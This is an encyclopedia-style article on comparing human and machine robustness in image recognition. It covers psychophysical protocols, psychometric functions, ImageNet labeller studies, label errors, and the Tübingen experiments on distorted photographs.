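# Human baselines for machine robustness

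## What a human baseline for robustness is

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on a task, used as a standard for judging a machine-learning model on the same task. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the input is degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. To compare a model's robustness with a human baseline, researchers test people on blurred photographs, noisy recordings or manipulated images, record how often they answer correctly, and compare the model's score with theirs. The work draws on machine learning and on psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on measured properties of a stimulus.

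A person and a classifier can both be asked to identify a bear in a photograph overlaid with grey static. The classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, receives the photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for every label. The person sees the photograph on a screen for a fraction of a second and clicks on one of sixteen icons. Psychophysicists call each presentation, together with its answer, a trial, and the person or program that answers an observer. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind in which people were still right on 50 to 60% of trials at a noise level where every network tested performed at chance, which is 6.25% with sixteen possible answers. The person and the classifier did not do quite the same task, so the difference in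 accuracy is not purely a measure of how well each copes with noise.

### What differs between the two observers

Exposure time, or how long a person sees the picture, makes a large difference. Laboratory studies often show the picture for 200 milliseconds, about one eye fixation, then immediately show a mask, a noise pattern that cuts short further visual processing. Wichmann and Geirhos use both the short exposure and the mask to limit people to fast recognition, with as little feedback as possible from later stages of the visual system. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent setting.

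*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a human baseline depends on viewing conditions. People answered 960 questions about pictures, each with two possible answers. When they glimpsed the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of twenty models that answered the same questions, thirteen beat the human score from the glimpse condition and six beat the score from the unhurried one. Some of the human gain came from the instructions, because people who read the question first knew what to look for. Reading it first added 5.2 points when viewing time was unlimited but only 1.8 points in a glimpse.

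Differences in resolution between what people and models see are easy to overlook. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a model receives an image that may be equally detailed everywhere. But many models shrink the image before they process it. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied when models that take both pictures and text rely on the picture and when they fall back on expectation. Three of the models take a fixed input of 224 or 336 pixels, and for these the shrinking removed most of the blur or noise that the researchers had added to the full-size image. The fitted effect of image clarity on the answers was close to zero, but it rose to about 0.3 on a log-odds scale when the researchers applied the same degradation after resizing. So an experimenter who shows people the full-size noisy picture and gives such a model the same file has given the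 people a harder stimulus, and may well report the model as robust.

In a forced-choice task, people must pick from a fixed set of answers, as a classifier does, instead of describing a picture however they like. The number of answers still affects accuracy. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 questions that they had reduced to a pair, human accuracy dropped by 16 to 21 points. The format can also determine whether a test detects an ability. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) played people synthetic speech that listeners in earlier work had been unable to transcribe. Their listeners could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards.

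People and networks also differ in practice and motivation. For *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, nineteen students completed two warm-up blocks before the ten that counted, and those who passed a set score earned a cash bonus. A network needs no bonus and does not tire over a long run of trials, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. A network has training in place of practice, and the two sides differ most in past experience. An adult has spent decades looking through rain, dirty windows and bad light, and nobody can list everything that adult has seen, whereas a network's training images are stored and can be listed.

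### Distortions and unfamiliar inputs

A distortion, also called a "corruption" in machine-learning papers, is a change to an image or sound, such as blur or noise, that leaves its correct label the same. Machine-learning papers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that this term has no clear meaning for a person, who has no finite, controlled training set. The usual settings of a distortion also can't be compared across types, because the width of a blur and the percentage of a contrast change, for example, are on unrelated scales.

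Their remedy is to measure a distortion by its effect on people. They take human accuracy on the distorted images, convert it to log-odds, subtract the same figure for undistorted images, and divide by the standard deviation of the undistorted scores. A result of −2 means that people did two standard deviations worse than on undistorted images, whatever the distortion was. Xu and colleagues applied this to an existing collection of human trials with 65 conditions, each one type of distortion at one strength. In seven conditions, people did not differ significantly from their performance on undistorted images, and in eleven they were not reliably better than chance. Those eleven are a poor test of a model, since people fail them too. The scores also depend on how the trials were run. Only four people saw each distorted condition, and a longer exposure time would presumably have shifted many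 of the scores.

### The psychometric function

An accuracy figure for "noisy pictures" depends on how much noise the experimenter chose to add. Psychophysicists therefore test several strengths and fit a curve, the psychometric function, that gives the share of correct answers at each one. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, set out a common form of it. With g for the guess rate and l for the lapse rate, it reads

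ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and ψ(x) is the expected share of correct answers. F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that represents the perceptual ability under study, with one parameter for its position and another for its steepness. The guess rate g is the share of correct answers an observer gets with no usable information, and researchers generally set it to 1/m in a forced choice among m answers. The lapse rate l is the share of trials the observer gets wrong however clear the stimulus is, for example because of a blink or a slipped finger. When x measures a distortion instead of a signal, F decreases from 1 on a clean image towards 0.

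With sixteen options, g is 1/16, or 0.0625. If l is 0.02, the curve lies between 6.25% and 98% correct, a span of 0.9175. At the midpoint, where F is 0.5, the observer is right on 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.9175, or about 52%, of trials. Researchers often take this midpoint as the threshold, the strength at which performance reaches a stated level. Interpreting that level requires knowing the number of options. With two options and the same lapse rate, the midpoint is 74% correct, and a score of 52% is barely above chance.

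A threshold can separate observers whom an average does not. Here are two invented ones, tested with sixteen options at five noise levels and with equally many trials at each:

| Noise level | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 52% | 80% |
| 4 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 (strongest) | 6% | 6% |
| Average | 52% | 52% |

A falls to 52% at level 3. B makes careless mistakes on easy pictures but still has 80% at level 3 and falls below 52% only between levels 3 and 4, so B has the higher noise threshold. The choice of levels can also reverse the ranking. A leads by 83% to 80% over levels 1 to 3, but B leads by 33% to 21% over levels 3 to 5.

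Leaving the lapse rate, l, out of a fit can distort the slope of the curve. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of a person who has done 299 trials of a two-option task, with a perfect score at the strongest stimulus. On the last trial the person blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers the score at that stimulus from 100% to 98%. If the fit assumes that l is zero, the slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. If l may vary a little, the slope barely changes. Wichmann and Hill cap l at 0.06 and write that a person who truly lapses more often needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". Observer B, with a lapse rate of 20%, would be excluded. The term has a different meaning for a model, because lapses of attention don't explain why a network mislabels a fifth of clean pictures.

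Researchers can fit the curve to people and models in the same way. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) does so for images that blend a duck into a rabbit. An image halfway between the two has no right answer, so the position of the curve measures an observer's bias towards one animal. The slope measures the observer's sensitivity to the change.

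### Three uses of a baseline

People use human baselines to mark progress, to test whether a model resembles human vision, and to set safety requirements. A baseline designed for one of these purposes can be unsuitable for another.

When used to measure progress, a human baseline shows whether a model has caught up with people on a benchmark. The comparison requires that people and models get the same items, options and scoring, and that people work in conditions where they can do reasonably well. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look at their own pace. Of the 101 benchmark reports they audited, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the rest stated a time limit. On one benchmark of fine visual detail, the published human score was 98.95%, but the best score Kang and colleagues obtained from people was 60.6%. They used a sample of the items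 and a fixed screen size, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but a model scoring 80% would be far below people by the published figure and far above them by the new one.

A test of resemblance checks whether a model reaches its answers in a way similar to how people do. Short exposures and masks suit this test because they limit human vision to the part that the model is supposed to imitate. Comparing accuracy is not enough, since two observers can score the same and fail on different images. Wichmann and Geirhos add that a model can be excellent for one purpose and poor for another, and they object to ranking models on a single scale.

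When a human baseline serves as a safety requirement, a system must meet it before anyone relies on the system. The people tested should be those who now do the job, with the time and tools the job gives them, so the test should not include a mask after 200 milliseconds unless the job does. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether novices or experts are the proper comparison. They also note that fatigue, which most experimenters try to remove, may be what needs studying if the work is tiring. An average may be the wrong statistic, since a rare miss can do more harm than many small errors. One way to write such a requirement is to measure how much an image can change before people's performance measurably falls, which is called the human-tolerated range, and to require that the model hold up across that range.

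### Performance and competence

When a carefully designed comparison still finds a gap between humans and machines, the gap may be in competence or in performance. Firestone (2020) borrows this distinction from linguistics in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind an ability, while performance is what the system does when someone prompts it to use them. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, which suggests that they expect it to fall.

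Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but this might only be because of the shape of their throats. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to give machines the same consideration: put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the people, or give each side a version of the task that fits it. A network trained on sharp, clean images can come to depend on fine detail, which noise destroys first. It might never have learned to depend on it if its eyesight had been as coarse as ours. Firestone cites work in which a human-like fovea, or a layer that simulates early visual cortex, made networks more robust to distortions. Part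 of the robustness gap may therefore come from the input and not from anything deeper. That matters a good deal when testing whether machines resemble humans, but much less to someone who has to rely on the classifier as it is, since a wrong label does the same harm whatever its cause.

The distinction is hard to apply with confidence. Firestone's example of a deep difference was judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which nine networks had performed at or near chance. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a larger standard network on 28,000 images, and it reached high accuracy on these problems. Firestone knew of the result and regarded the method as inefficient brute force. When trained on only 1,000 images, the network did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones, but Funke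 and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this because no adult comes to the task with so little visual experience.

### A checklist and a case

Funke and colleagues make five recommendations for comparing people with machines. Researchers should isolate the property in question, since people and machines differ in many ways at once, and align the experimental conditions. They should not assume that a mechanism sufficient for a task is necessary for it, and they should test whether the finding generalises beyond the original setting. They should also resist human bias, the habit of assuming that a machine that succeeds must have done so the way a person would.

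One of their experiments shows why the last two belong on the list. People correctly distinguished closed outlines from open ones 88% of the time, and a network did so 99.95% of the time. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black, but the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour of the lines without retraining it.

The case for aligning conditions begins with a 2016 study by Shimon Ullman and three colleagues. They cropped photographs of objects or lowered their resolution, step by step, until more than half of the people could no longer name the object. Near the end, one more small reduction made recognition rates drop sharply. If 90% of people can name the object in the last image before the drop and 20% can name it in the next one, the "recognition gap" is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer-vision models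 tested on the same images. Ullman's team concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the models lacked.

But people had selected those crops, and a fragment that people can barely recognise may not be at the limit for a network. Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a network in place of the participants. They used BagNet-33, which classifies images from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Starting from the whole picture, they repeatedly cropped it or reduced its resolution, each time keeping the version for which the network gave the correct class the highest probability. They stopped when that probability fell below 0.5 for every smaller version, which left the network's own smallest recognisable crop. On Ullman's original images, the probability was on average 0.99 higher for this crop than for the best of the smaller versions.

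The 0.99 comes from the probabilities of a single network, which can jump from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step, while the 0.71 is a share of people, who disagree among themselves, so the two numbers are not quite comparable. Still, a sharp drop is evidently not unique to human vision. Humans and the network still differ in which fragments they need, but that is a smaller claim than the one Ullman's team made.

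### What equal conditions leave out

Firestone concedes that equating conditions is sometimes "impossible or undesirable". This is especially true for robustness, because controlled experiments remove much of what keeps people accurate in bad conditions. Someone unsure of a blurred shape can look again, move closer or wait for it to move. Cowley and colleagues describe a driver who knows what street signs mean and how pedestrians behave, and so expects pedestrians in certain places before seeing any. People shown only a cropped image of a pedestrian for 200 milliseconds can't use that knowledge or look again, so a model that matches their score has matched them on a task that drivers don't perform.

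Cowley and colleagues also warn that past experience can inflate the human score on a narrow task and make an algorithm look worse than it is. A driver's capacity to attend to several things at once can also lead them to miss a pedestrian. Whether to control for experience depends on how the baseline will be used. A test of how closely a machine resembles humans has good reason to control for it, but a safety requirement should include it and allow the machine whatever extra frames and sensors it will have on the road.

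A baseline that includes human abilities still has to measure them. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. People make mistakes even when they have time to look. In the most favourable condition that Kang and colleagues tested, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the stronger models, most of these questions came from three benchmarks, two of which depend on fine detail in high-resolution images. Kang and colleagues suspect that the screen was too small for some of the targets, and they advise experimenters to let people zoom in or to label the human score as limited by the display.

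## Trained people against models on ImageNet

The most quoted human baseline in machine learning is an error rate of about 5% on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that the standard test divides into 1,000 classes. The person tested could look at each photograph for as long as they liked. The list of classes, which includes 118 kinds of dog, made the task hard.

### One labeller's 5.1%

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared two people with GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet competition. A web page showed each person one test photograph at a time beside the full list of classes, with 13 example images for each class. The person chose five classes, and the answer counted as correct if the photograph's official label was among them. The first person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1%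 wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of these errors happened because the second person hadn't noticed that the right class was on the list. GoogLeNet did worse than the first person on the same images, with 6.8% wrong, but better than the second, with 5.8% wrong.

People and the network also made different kinds of errors. Of the first labeller's errors, 37% were confusions between similar classes, mostly animals, and 24% were overlooked classes. Of GoogLeNet's errors, 21% involved small or thin objects and 13% involved photographs with a filter that changed the colours or contrast. Russakovsky and colleagues traced none of the labeller's errors to either of these causes. The labeller and GoogLeNet therefore differed more in robustness than in overall error rate, where the difference was 1.7 points.

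In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% under the same five-guess rule, 0.16 percentage points below the labeller's. The paper described this as the first published case of a machine surpassing humans on this challenge. But the labeller had made about 76 errors in only 1,500 images, so the labeller's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 6%. The machine's score also came from six networks combined, and the best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. Combining people can reduce errors too. At least one of the two labellers was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 images they had both seen, though a team could only reach that rate by knowing whom to believe when they disagreed. He et al. added that their result was not evidence that machines recognise objects better than people in general.

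### What counts as a correct answer

Researchers call the five-guess rule top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy allows one guess, which has to match the official label. Multi-label accuracy also allows one guess but accepts any label that fits the picture. If y is the official label, p₁ to p₅ are the observer's guesses in order and L is the set of all labels that fit, an answer is correct when

- p₁ = y, for top-1 accuracy
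- y is one of p₁ to p₅, for top-5 accuracy
- p₁ is in L, for multi-label accuracy

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows why top-1 and top-5 accuracy can mislead. One photograph has a groom, a suit and a gown in the foreground, but its official label is "picket fence", so anyone who answers "groom" is marked wrong under top-1. Top-5 can be too lenient. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and an observer who can't tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct. Across 72 networks, the median top-1 score was 8.9 points below the multi-label score, and the median top-5 score was 7.4 points above it. The networks' ranking hardly changed between the three measures, so any of them would work for choosing between networks.

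The choice of measure matters more when comparing networks with people, because a network can learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the class "desktop computer". Most of its photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, while two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. A person who has not studied the training images can't know which label ImageNet tends to use, and would lose points under top-1 for reasons unrelated to eyesight.

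### Five labellers and 2,000 photographs

Multi-label accuracy requires someone to decide which labels fit each image. Three of the authors, known as labellers A, B and C, did this for 40,683 images. About half came from ImageNet's validation set and the rest from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected by closely following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Networks' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. The three labellers marked each of the 72 networks' 182,597 distinct answers as correct or incorrect. They found more than one correct label on 18.2% of the ImageNet images.

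After six months away from the data, A, B and C began training together with two newcomers, D and E. They practised on ImageNet photographs that were not in the test and received immediate feedback. Each practice set focused on something they found difficult, such as terriers, monkeys or electric rays. They also wrote a 400-page guide with entries on 431 classes, and a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience checked some of the hardest breeds. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example images per class, compared with 13 in the earlier study.

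All five then labelled the same 2,000 photographs over 28 days, with 1,000 from each set in shuffled order. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but a hard one could take 40 minutes. The group reviewed the labels a second time because people sometimes gave answers that no network had given. For this review, they mixed in network answers and barred the labellers from looking up their own answers.

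| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
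| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

FixRes, the best network of the time, was trained on a billion Instagram photographs. On ImageNet it scored above A and B and 1.8 points (18 images) below E. A paired test of E against FixRes gave p = 0.037, but this is weaker evidence than such a p-value would normally be, because E was chosen as the best of five people after the scores were in. On ImageNet as a whole, people and the best network scored about the same.

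Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the error rate of FixRes rose 5.9 points, from 4.5% to 10.4%. The human labellers' average error rate rose from 4.8% to 5.4%, and no labeller lost more than 0.9 points. A near-perfect starting score doesn't explain the labellers' smaller drop, because they and FixRes started with similar error rates.

The gap was wider on the 590 classes that are objects rather than animals or other organisms. Labeller C, who did best on these classes, scored 99.1% and 99.8% on the two sets, about 4 and 11 points above FixRes. People mostly made mistakes on animals. Of the ten images that all five labellers got wrong, nine showed dogs and one a monkey, whereas 19 of the 27 images that every network got wrong showed objects.

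These results also undercut the claims of 2015. By Shankar and colleagues' measure, the networks of that time were 3 to 9 percentage points behind the five labellers. Labeller E had an error rate of 2.7% with one guess per image, about half the 5.1% of the first labeller in 2014, who had five guesses. The images and labels differed between the two tests, as did the labellers' training and reference material, but 5.1% was evidently not the limit of human ability.

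### Whether the authors are a fair baseline

People need some training if the test is to measure their vision, because someone who doesn't know that "letter opener" is an option won't choose it, however well they see one. Laboratory studies of distorted photographs avoid this problem by reducing the choice to sixteen everyday categories. If a test keeps all 1,000 classes, people have to learn the list, and Shankar and colleagues tested themselves because they could hardly persuade anyone else to put in the work. Their scores are a reasonable baseline for measuring progress on ImageNet, since the networks were trained on the classes too, but a poor guide to what an untrained person would score.

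The larger worry is that the labellers knew the purpose of the experiment. Four of the paper's six authors had created ImageNetV2, so at least three of the five labellers, all of them authors, must have helped to build one of the two sets they were tested on. A, B and C had seen all the test images and had helped to decide which answers were correct. D and E had not seen the images, so their results are the best defence of the study. Both scored above FixRes on both sets and lost less than a point on ImageNetV2. But they took part in the second review of the labels, so their scores are not fully independent either.

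About three quarters of the images typically took the labellers no more than a minute each. On the ImageNetV2 images in this group, the labellers scored between 97.5% and 99.7% and FixRes scored 92.3%, so long study of hard images does not explain the gap. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether people with less training would be as robust.

### How much of the ImageNetV2 drop is real

ImageNetV2 may simply contain harder images than the original ImageNet. Recht and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows its labelled class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some of the many mediocre photographs in the candidate pool got eight or nine votes by luck and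 passed for good ones.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which α and β describe how image quality varies in the unfiltered pool. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the pool. With ten workers and α and β both equal to 2, 29% of the new set is no better than a random draw from the pool. When the researchers showed each image to 40 new workers, an average of 85.2% agreed with the label on ImageNet and 80.7% on ImageNetV2. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in top-1 accuracy unexplained.

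Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 to single-label scoring. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of ImageNet images, so a network is more likely to be marked wrong for a sensible answer on ImageNetV2. Across the 315 networks they tested, top-1 accuracy, which accepts only one label per image, was roughly 6 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 of the networks dropped by less than one point.

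But the labels for the two sets came from different projects. For ImageNet, Anzaku and colleagues used labels from Beyer and colleagues, who had asked crowd workers to judge candidates proposed by six networks. For ImageNetV2, they used labels their own team had produced. A more thorough search finds more valid labels per image, which makes a test easier. Shankar and colleagues used one procedure for both sets, and in their samples of 1,000 images the shares with several labels were much closer, at 30.0% and 34.4%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and found several labels on 33.3% of the images, twice the share in the labels Anzaku and colleagues used. The comparison by Anzaku and colleagues therefore probably understates networks' accuracy on ImageNet, and so understates the drop on ImageNetV2.

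The human result and the later criticism are mostly compatible. Single-label scoring does exaggerate the drop, since networks lost only 5 to 8 points when Shankar and colleagues allowed several labels on both sets. The remaining drop conflicts with the strongest conclusion of Anzaku and colleagues, that networks on average do as well on ImageNetV2 or better, but they acknowledge in their results section that some difference persists after they account for the number of labels. The work on selection frequency suggests that the labellers kept their accuracy on pictures that were, on average, somewhat less clear, while the networks did not. This is a difference in robustness, but it is weaker evidence that networks fail on new pictures of exactly the same difficulty.

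### Wrong labels

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues judged that 5 of their 1,500 test images, or 0.3%, were mislabeled. Volkov and colleagues put the share of mislabeled images in the validation set at about 12%. Much of the difference probably comes from how people check a label. The original crowd workers saw one proposed class at a time and decided whether it was present. Beyer and colleagues point out that "quill" can seem right for a photograph until someone suggests "feather boa".

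Wrong labels can also raise a network's score. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, matched the original label on 91.3% of the images that show any ImageNet class. At most 88.5 of those percentage points can come from images whose original label the new annotators confirmed. The rest must come from images with a wrong label, which make up 8.6% of the total, so EVA-02 repeated at least about a third of the wrong labels. A person who named those objects correctly would have been marked wrong. EVA-02 may have learned the wrong labels from training images with the same mistakes, or the objects may just look alike.

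Wrong labels are most common among the images that look most useful for testing robustness. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all get wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Choosing images that every classifier gets wrong selects for wrong labels because, by these figures, about a fifth of wrongly labelled images meet that condition, compared with fewer than one in fifty correctly labelled ones. On ImageNetV2, 67% of such images had wrong labels.

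People would also score badly on a benchmark made of images that networks got wrong, because many of the official labels are wrong. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet photographs in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, had no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures from those the networks had failed on, and only about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

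The hard images remain hard for models even when their labels are correct. Guo selected the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models scored 22% on the full selection and 44% on the 444 images that two separate relabelling projects agreed were correctly labelled and showed only one class. On 14% of all validation images, the two projects disagree about whether the original label is right, a share far larger than the difference in accuracy between the best people and the best networks.

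### Model scores since 2020

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every apparent mistake that two networks newer than FixRes made on the multi-label ImageNet set, and found that nearly half were correct answers or had unclear or faulty labels. The reviewers then rescored labeller E's stored answers with the updated labels. E scored 97.4%, and the better network, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%. On objects, E was still ahead by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image. The review somewhat favoured the networks, because the reviewers rechecked E's mistakes only where a network had also failed. More than a third of the networks' remaining errors, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle, would be obvious to people.

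Vasudevan and colleagues compared people and networks only on the original ImageNet images, so their result does not show whether the gap on ImageNetV2 has closed. They also checked 100 of one network's apparent errors on ImageNetV2 and judged that 47 were not mistakes, close to the 44% on ImageNet. Corrections at that rate would roughly halve a network's drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2.

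The scores that Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026 look lower. EVA-02 scored 91.4% on their new labels. General-purpose models that take both pictures and text did worse, with 77.6% for GPT-5.4 and 77.0% for Qwen3-VL, though both gained 5 to 6 points from the corrections. But GPT-5.4 beat EVA-02 by 46% to 36% on the single-label images where the annotators had rejected the original label. The answer format affects these models' scores too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-OneVision scored 43% when it had to copy a class name exactly from a list of 1,000, and 62% when it could answer freely and software matched the answer to the nearest class.

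None of these 2026 scores can be compared with the human 97.4%. Greedy Soups and EVA-02 have almost the same top-1 accuracy on the original labels, 90.9% and 91.3%, but Greedy Soups gets 98.6% on the 2022 corrected labels and EVA-02 gets 91.4% on the 2026 ones. The 2022 reviewers started from a network's answer and asked whether it could be right, while the 2026 annotators saw suggestions from models and marked the objects that stand out when a person first looks at the picture. The five labellers' answers from 2020 still exist for 1,000 of the relabelled images, and scoring them against the 2026 labels would take far less work than training new people.

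## Distorted photographs in the laboratory, 2018 and 2021

Researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany gave people a fifth of a second to look at each photograph and 16 everyday categories to choose from, whereas the ImageNet labellers could spend 40 minutes on a photograph but had to choose among 1,000 classes. The Tübingen researchers ran their test on a large scale twice. In 2018, people recognised distorted photographs better than networks did on nearly every distortion. By 2021, the best networks did better than people on most distortions.

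### The Tübingen protocol

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, seated each person in a dark room, 123 cm from the screen, with a chin rest to keep the head still. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds and had four steps:

1. A small square in the centre of the screen showed the person where to look (300 ms).
2. The photograph appeared (200 ms).
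3. A noise mask replaced it (200 ms).
4. Sixteen icons appeared, and the person clicked on one, guessing if necessary (1,500 ms).

The icons stood for airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck. People could change their answers until time ran out. Trials with no click counted as errors. These made up 1.9% of trials, so the deadline itself lowered their accuracy by two percentage points at most.

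The viewing distance determines how large the picture appears. At 123 cm, a photograph about 6.5 cm wide covers three degrees of the visual field, which is little more than the area people see most sharply. Screen calibration matters most for faint pictures, which a badly adjusted screen could wipe out. To reduce a photograph to contrast c, the researchers replaced each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, with cv + (1 − c)/2. At 1% contrast, every value lies between 0.495 and 0.505, which leaves at most four of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

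The mask was 1/f noise, a random pattern whose amplitude is proportional to 1/f, where f is spatial frequency (how fine the detail is). Natural photographs have roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail.

### From 1,000 outputs to 16 answers

To compare networks with people, the researchers had to reduce ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories. They used WordNet, a database that sorts words into broader and narrower terms, to assign 227 of the classes to these categories, and ignored the rest. In 2018 they scored each category by adding up the probabilities of its classes, and in 2021 by averaging them.

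Summing and averaging the class probabilities can give different answers. Suppose a network gives 0.4% to each of 100 dog breeds and 30% to the only class in another category. The sum for dogs is 40%, so the answer is "dog", but the average is 0.4%, so the answer is the other category. Summing favours categories with many classes, and a network that spread its probability evenly across all classes would always answer "dog".

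Averaging follows from assuming that all 16 categories are equally common, as they were in the experiments. Let p(k|x) be the probability the network gives to class k for image x, and let category C contain n classes. If the network learned from equally common classes, p(k|x) is proportional to p(x|k), the probability of the image given the class. In the test, each category has a prior probability of 1/16, and each class within it has 1/(16n). Bayes' rule then gives

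p(C|x) ∝ Σ p(x|k) / (16n) ∝ (1/n) Σ p(k|x)

where the sums run over the classes in C. The last expression is the average. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, also considered retraining each network's final layer to give 16 answers. They decided against it because the choices involved in training could bias the result. In one small network, ShuffleNet, the final layer holds more than half of all the parameters.

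### Three networks and twelve distortions

The 2018 experiments compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, three networks trained on ImageNet. People completed 82,880 trials in twelve experiments, one per distortion. Most experiments had five or six observers, all of them students, and one of the researchers took part in nine of the twelve.

People and networks did about equally well on the two distortions that changed only the colours. People had a small lead on low contrast and on two changes to the spatial frequencies that make up the picture. They had a larger lead on the other seven: blur (also called low-pass filtering), high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), random noise added to every pixel, rotation by quarter turns, and three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble the picture in different ways.

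When people could no longer make out the object, they spread their guesses fairly evenly over the 16 categories. By contrast, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every photograph with strong noise, and "dog" or "bird" to those with strong phase noise, one of the frequency changes. The summing rule may have contributed to the "dog" answers, but Geirhos and colleagues found that the number of classes per category did not fully explain these preferences, which varied between distortions. The networks' confidence was also a poor indicator of failure, because under pixel noise and the eidolon distortions all three networks became more certain again at some of the stronger levels.

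The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted originals. The networks still did worse than people, although this earlier exposure should have helped them.

### Training on the distortions

A network might do badly on noisy photographs because it has never seen any. To test this, the researchers trained copies of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, from scratch on distorted photographs, with one distortion per copy. Each copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. The training slightly improved performance on a few other distortions and worsened it on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount.

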